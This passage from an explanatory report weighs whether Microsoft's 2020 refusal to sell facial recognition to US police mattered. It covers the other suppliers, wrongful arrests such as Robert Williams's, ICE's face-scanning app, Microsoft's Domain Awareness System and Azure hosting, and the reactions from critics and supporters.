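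## Whether the refusal changed anything, and what critics said

Critics who called the refusal an empty gesture argued that Microsoft had given up no sales, that police could buy facial recognition elsewhere, and that the company had kept the rest of its police business. All three claims are largely true, but some weaken the case for the refusal more than others.

### No current sales to give up

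Smith said that no US police department was buying facial recognition from Microsoft. For that reason, Albert Fox Cahn and Will Luckman of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called the company's stand "nothing more than free PR" in their Fast Company article *Microsoft needs to stop selling surveillance to the NYPD*.

Outsiders could not verify Smith's statement. BuzzFeed News asked Amazon, IBM and Microsoft which police departments, if any, had used their facial recognition, and all three refused to say. Smith's statement also did not rule out an earlier trial or indirect use through another company's software.

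The refusal did rule out future sales, and Microsoft could probably have won some. An algorithm it submitted to the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2018 finished near the top in many categories of one-to-many search, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. IBM and Amazon had never submitted one. There was also demand, since Microsoft had already turned down a California agency that asked for the technology.

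It is hard to estimate the value of those sales. Futurum Group's *IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Suspend Police Access to Facial Recognition Tech* cited a forecast of $8 billion for the facial recognition market by 2022, but that was a worldwide figure, of which US police would have accounted for only part. Microsoft could afford to lose the sales more easily than a specialist could. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN that facial recognition was the specialists' "bread and butter".

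The consultancy Access Partnership's *Primer to Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) warned that the companies' voluntary restraint "may evaporate" without permanent regulation. Congress has not regulated police use, but Microsoft's contract terms still contained the police rule in 2026. Microsoft lost little when Smith announced the refusal, but it has gone without this business for more than six years.

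### Who supplied the police

The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) called the three companies' announcements "largely symbolic" because none was a big player in the industry. An Associated Press report carried by TribLive named Tokyo-based NEC and the European companies Idemia and Gemalto as leaders in US government contracts for facial recognition. CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) reported that several suppliers said they would keep selling to the police. The figures below come from CNN, The New York Times, Biometric Update and *Tech giants face off with police*, which relayed reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

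| Supplier | Reported police business in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Clearview AI | About 2,400 police accounts, some of them free trials |
| NEC | Licences to 20 law enforcement agencies, plus sales through other companies |
| Idemia | Work with the New York Police Department |
| DataWorks Plus | A $5.5 million system for Michigan, with algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing |
| Ayonix | 60 to 70 police contracts, only some of them in the United States |

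Police had been using facial recognition for years. A 2016 study by Georgetown University's law school, cited by CNN, found that one in four state or local police departments had access to it. The New York police ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, according to *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the website of the Ban the Scan campaign.

Smith had conceded much of this when he warned against letting responsible companies "cede this market" (quoted by Vanian). He thought this was why Congress should act, but his critics thought it meant Microsoft deserved little credit.

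His warning also implied that the police might end up with worse products. If no department was using Microsoft's software, the refusal could have done this harm only by preventing departments from buying it later.

### Robert Williams's arrest

Microsoft's decision mattered little to the searches police were already running, as a wrongful arrest in Detroit shows. In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a Shinola shop there. Katherine Johnston, an investigator at a loss-prevention firm, reviewed the security video and sent police a copy. Five months later, a Michigan State Police examiner searched the state's collection of 49 million photographs for a match to a still from the video.

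DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company that began with software for managing arrest photographs, supplied the search system. The system used algorithms from NEC and Rank One, and each would have produced its own row of candidates with confidence scores. The candidates included the driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who worked for a car parts supplier.

The examiner sent Williams's photograph to the Detroit police with a warning in bold capitals that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest. Detectives put it in a line-up of six and showed it to Johnston, who had apparently seen the thief only on video. She chose Williams. In January 2020 officers handcuffed him in front of his wife and two young daughters, and the police held him for 30 hours. He had posted a video online while driving home from work on the evening of the theft, but the police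 had not checked whether he had an alibi. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the county prosecutor's office apologised after The New York Times published its story.

None of the software came from Microsoft, so an earlier refusal would not have protected Williams. The case lends some support to Smith's warning about less careful sellers, because a DataWorks manager said the company did not formally measure its systems' accuracy or bias. But CNN reported that NEC's algorithm was among the most accurate in government tests.

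Better software might not have saved Williams either. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search of 49 million photographs would return about 490 false matches. These people would tend to look like the thief, and a witness shown one of them alongside five less similar faces could easily choose the wrong man. The most serious failure was that the detectives did so little to check the match.

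### Wrongful arrests since the refusal

Williams's was the first such arrest to become widely known. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (Yu and Wessler, ACLU, April 2026) counted 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on false matches. By their dates, 11 of those arrests came after June 2020. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 2026) raised the total to 15.

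These cases show that police went on using facial recognition and making similar mistakes. Yu and Wessler found that at least seven of the arrests followed a line-up in which the witness saw a face the software had chosen. Because these are only the cases that became public, they cannot show how often searches go wrong, or whether there would have been more arrests without the refusal.

Bias in the software does not explain every case. Most of the people arrested were Black, but Robert Dillon, the Florida man in the ACLU's June announcement, is white. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* noted that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups. A department using one of those algorithms can still arrest the wrong person if its officers skip the rest of the investigation.

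Courts and settlements have begun to address that problem directly. Detroit's settlement with Williams bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly identified him as a cheque fraudster from a face match alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Unlike a single supplier's refusal, rules like these apply whichever company made the software.

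### Access without a purchase

Police can also get matches without buying a product. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran it through facial recognition and sent back her name. In Dillon's case, the search used a statewide system run by a sheriff's office in another part of Florida.

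The federal government may now give police access to facial recognition on a much larger scale. In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed that ICE planned to give local police a face-scanning app called the Task Force Module. *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) put the number of departments at more than 1,200, in 32 states.

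An officer would photograph someone's face, and the app would search more than 250 million government records, including visa files. It would then either tell the officer not to detain the person or give the officer a reference code to get more information from ICE. The government would keep the photograph for 15 years, even if it showed a US citizen, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

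The figure of 1,200 appears to count departments that could receive the app, not those known to have it. NPR put the number in ICE's Task Force Model, a programme that lets local officers make immigration arrests during their ordinary duties, at about 1,300. ICE's own count had reached 2,067 by 1 December 2026, but *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026) found no record of how many had received the app, or whether any had.

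Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* pointed out that the privacy document behind these reports gives a launch date of 24 September 2025 but describes the project as still in development. According to a November 2025 report recorded in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, Customs and Border Protection had already launched a similar app for local police, called Mobile Identify.

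None of these accounts links the Task Force Module to Microsoft. If the app used Microsoft's facial recognition, the company's contract terms would bar local police from using it, even though a federal agency had supplied it. If it used another company's software, those terms would not apply, and a department that had never bought facial recognition could start scanning faces on the street.

### Microsoft's other police business

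On 30 June 2020, 18 civil rights and activist groups asked Microsoft in a letter to stop selling and supporting the Domain Awareness System, the surveillance platform it had built with the New York Police Department. Vanian (2020) reported in *Civil rights groups urge Microsoft to end NYPD partnership* that the groups accused the company of seeking "public accolades" for giving up a technology from which it had "never profited". The signatories included Fight for the Future and the National Action Network, founded by the Reverend Al Sharpton. Microsoft declined to comment to Vanian.

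The Domain Awareness System lets officers search camera footage, licence-plate readings and police records in one place. Microsoft and the police began work on it around 2009. By 2016 it held two billion licence-plate images and drew on more than 9,000 camera feeds. According to the letter, the department planned to spend $31.4 million on the system in 2020. Microsoft also sold versions to other governments, and Fast Company reported that New York City received a 30% commission on each sale.

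This was police business that Microsoft actually had, and the refusal did not affect it or the contracts that employees had asked the company to cancel. The platform can track people without recognising their faces, because a licence plate also reveals where its owner has been. Cahn and Luckman argued that the platform also helped power the department's facial recognition software.

Two weeks after the letter, Michael Kwet published a wider investigation in The Intercept (2020). He called the refusal a "PR stunt" that distracted from the other services Microsoft provided to police. He reported that police in Atlanta, Chicago and Detroit used Azure together with video systems from Genetec, which had worked closely with Microsoft for more than 20 years. In Detroit these systems supported Project Green Light, through which about 2,800 cameras at shops, churches and other sites sent live video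 to the police.

Kwet mentioned Robert Williams's arrest in his account of Detroit, but that does not mean Microsoft's cloud played a part in the arrest. The picture of the thief came from the shop's security video, and the state police used DataWorks's system to search for a match.

His most direct evidence concerned Veritone, a California company whose IDentify software compares faces in video with police databases of known offenders. IDentify ran on Azure, and Microsoft listed it in its online app store as a facial recognition product for law enforcement. It could also save the faces of unknown people and keep watching for them. Veritone's chief executive said that police had used IDentify on Azure to help catch "hundreds and hundreds" of suspects and violent offenders. The company claimed that about 150 locations used its services but did not reveal how many used IDentify. Kwet identified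 one, the police in Anaheim, California, who began a pilot in 2019.

Microsoft also declined to comment to The Intercept. Kwet acknowledged that the company did not have to announce such partnerships, so some of those he described might already have ended. Still, he showed that Microsoft could refuse to sell its own facial recognition to the police and still earn money when they used someone else's.

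### Whether hosting is the same as selling

Kwet anticipated the reply that Microsoft is a "neutral" cloud provider and that its customers decide how to use its services. That reply has some merit, because a company that sells facial recognition designs the software and is responsible for its errors, while a host rents out computing that can run almost any program. Removing Veritone from Azure might also have achieved little, because its software was already available on Amazon's cloud for government customers.

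Kwet answered that Microsoft was paid to run these services and worked with the companies as partners. If customers were offering sex trafficking services on Azure, he wrote, Microsoft would surely close their accounts. The comparison shows that a host can set limits, but trafficking is a crime, while police facial recognition was legal in most of the country. Microsoft could have refused to host it, but whether it should have depends on how harmful one thinks police use is.

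The evidence of partnership is more damaging. Microsoft advertised IDentify to police, appeared in a Veritone promotional video and was helping Genetec build software to analyse Chicago's surveillance data. A neutral host would not usually help the companies it hosts find customers. The claim that Microsoft was only a host is weaker still for the Domain Awareness System, which it built itself. Its best defence there is that its refusal covered facial recognition, not every police surveillance tool.

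In 2025 Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit, showing that it will sometimes act against a cloud customer. Privacy International's *Big Tech's bind with military and intelligence agencies* called this a significant change. Microsoft had earlier said that it had no information about the kind of data the unit kept in its cloud, so a host may find it hard to enforce its own rules. But Microsoft can no longer easily argue that a customer's use of Azure is not its concern.

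The refusal had some substance, since it closed off a line of business that Microsoft was well placed to enter, but it was narrow. It covered one product and left hosting and the Domain Awareness System untouched. Redmond Channel Partner called Smith's declaration "a bit hollow or misleadingly narrow", though it was writing about the gap for federal agencies.

### Support, and the effect on legislation

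Civil liberties groups welcomed the refusal but were not satisfied by it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts called it "a positive step" that civil rights organisations had sought for years. In January 2019 the ACLU had led more than 80 groups in asking Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. Google agreed early on, but Microsoft instead promoted legislation that the ACLU considered too permissive. Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the companies' action in 2020, "as little and as late as it may be".

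These groups used the announcement mainly to argue for legislation. Like the ACLU, New America pressed lawmakers, and it put its demand that they "act now" in the title of its press release.

The sponsors of the June 2020 moratorium bill cited the companies' pledges, but Quartz's *The lobbyists set to fight a US ban on police facial recognition* presented the bill as a response to several pressures, including the protests and the news of Williams's arrest.

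There is little evidence beyond timing that the refusal influenced cities and states. Boston banned government use of facial recognition within weeks of it, but San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Cambridge and Springfield had already adopted bans, and California had blocked the technology on police body cameras. The ACLU had campaigned for all of these measures. By 2026 more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions had banned police use, and the companies' announcements may have helped some of the later campaigns.

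### Objections from supporters of police use

Other critics thought Microsoft should have kept offering the technology. Tovah LaDier, who led the International Biometrics and Identity Association, an industry trade body, told HSToday that in their statements the three companies seemed to confuse facial recognition with mass surveillance and racial profiling. She worried that the public would turn against other uses, such as finding missing children and checking travellers' identities. Rustom Kanga, chief executive of the supplier iOmniscient, said that police brutality was a "management issue" and that taking technology away would not solve it.

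LaDier had a point about the range of uses, since checking a passport photograph is very different from searching for an unknown suspect. But Smith had limited the refusal to police departments, so Microsoft could still sell to airports or charities.

In Britain, *Suspending police use of facial recognition technology could 'allow crime to flourish'* (Jacques, 2020) reported fears about how such limits would affect policing. American police chiefs continued to promote the technology. The Major Cities Chiefs Association's *FRT in Modern Policing* (2021) described it as a powerful tool for identifying people and closing cases faster, and noted that more agencies were adopting it.

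Microsoft belonged to the IJIS Institute, a trade body that had promoted police use of facial recognition and whose members also included IBM and Amazon. In 2019 the institute worked with the International Association of Chiefs of Police on a catalogue of uses for the technology. According to Quartz, one suggestion was to put the software on body cameras and alert officers when someone they had stopped resembled a wanted person. Microsoft had rejected a similar plan in California.

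Police departments also told CNN that officers, not software, decide whom to arrest. This is legally true, but it is a weak safeguard if officers simply accept the match. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cited a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely ignored their own rules and arrested the most likely match without investigating first.

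The sharpest attack came from Richard Grenell, until recently President Donald Trump's acting director of national intelligence, who wrote on Twitter that Microsoft should be barred from federal contracts and that "there should be consequences for not selling technology to police departments". Bloomberg Law's *Trump Retweets Call for Microsoft Ban From Federal Contracts* (2020) reported on 12 June, the day after the refusal, that Trump had retweeted the message. Microsoft had much more at stake than police sales. The year before, it had won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump retweets call for keeping Microsoft out of federal contracts* (2020). The retweet had no legal force, and Microsoft remained a federal supplier. Still, it had taken a political risk over technology that, by its own account, it was not selling to any US police department.
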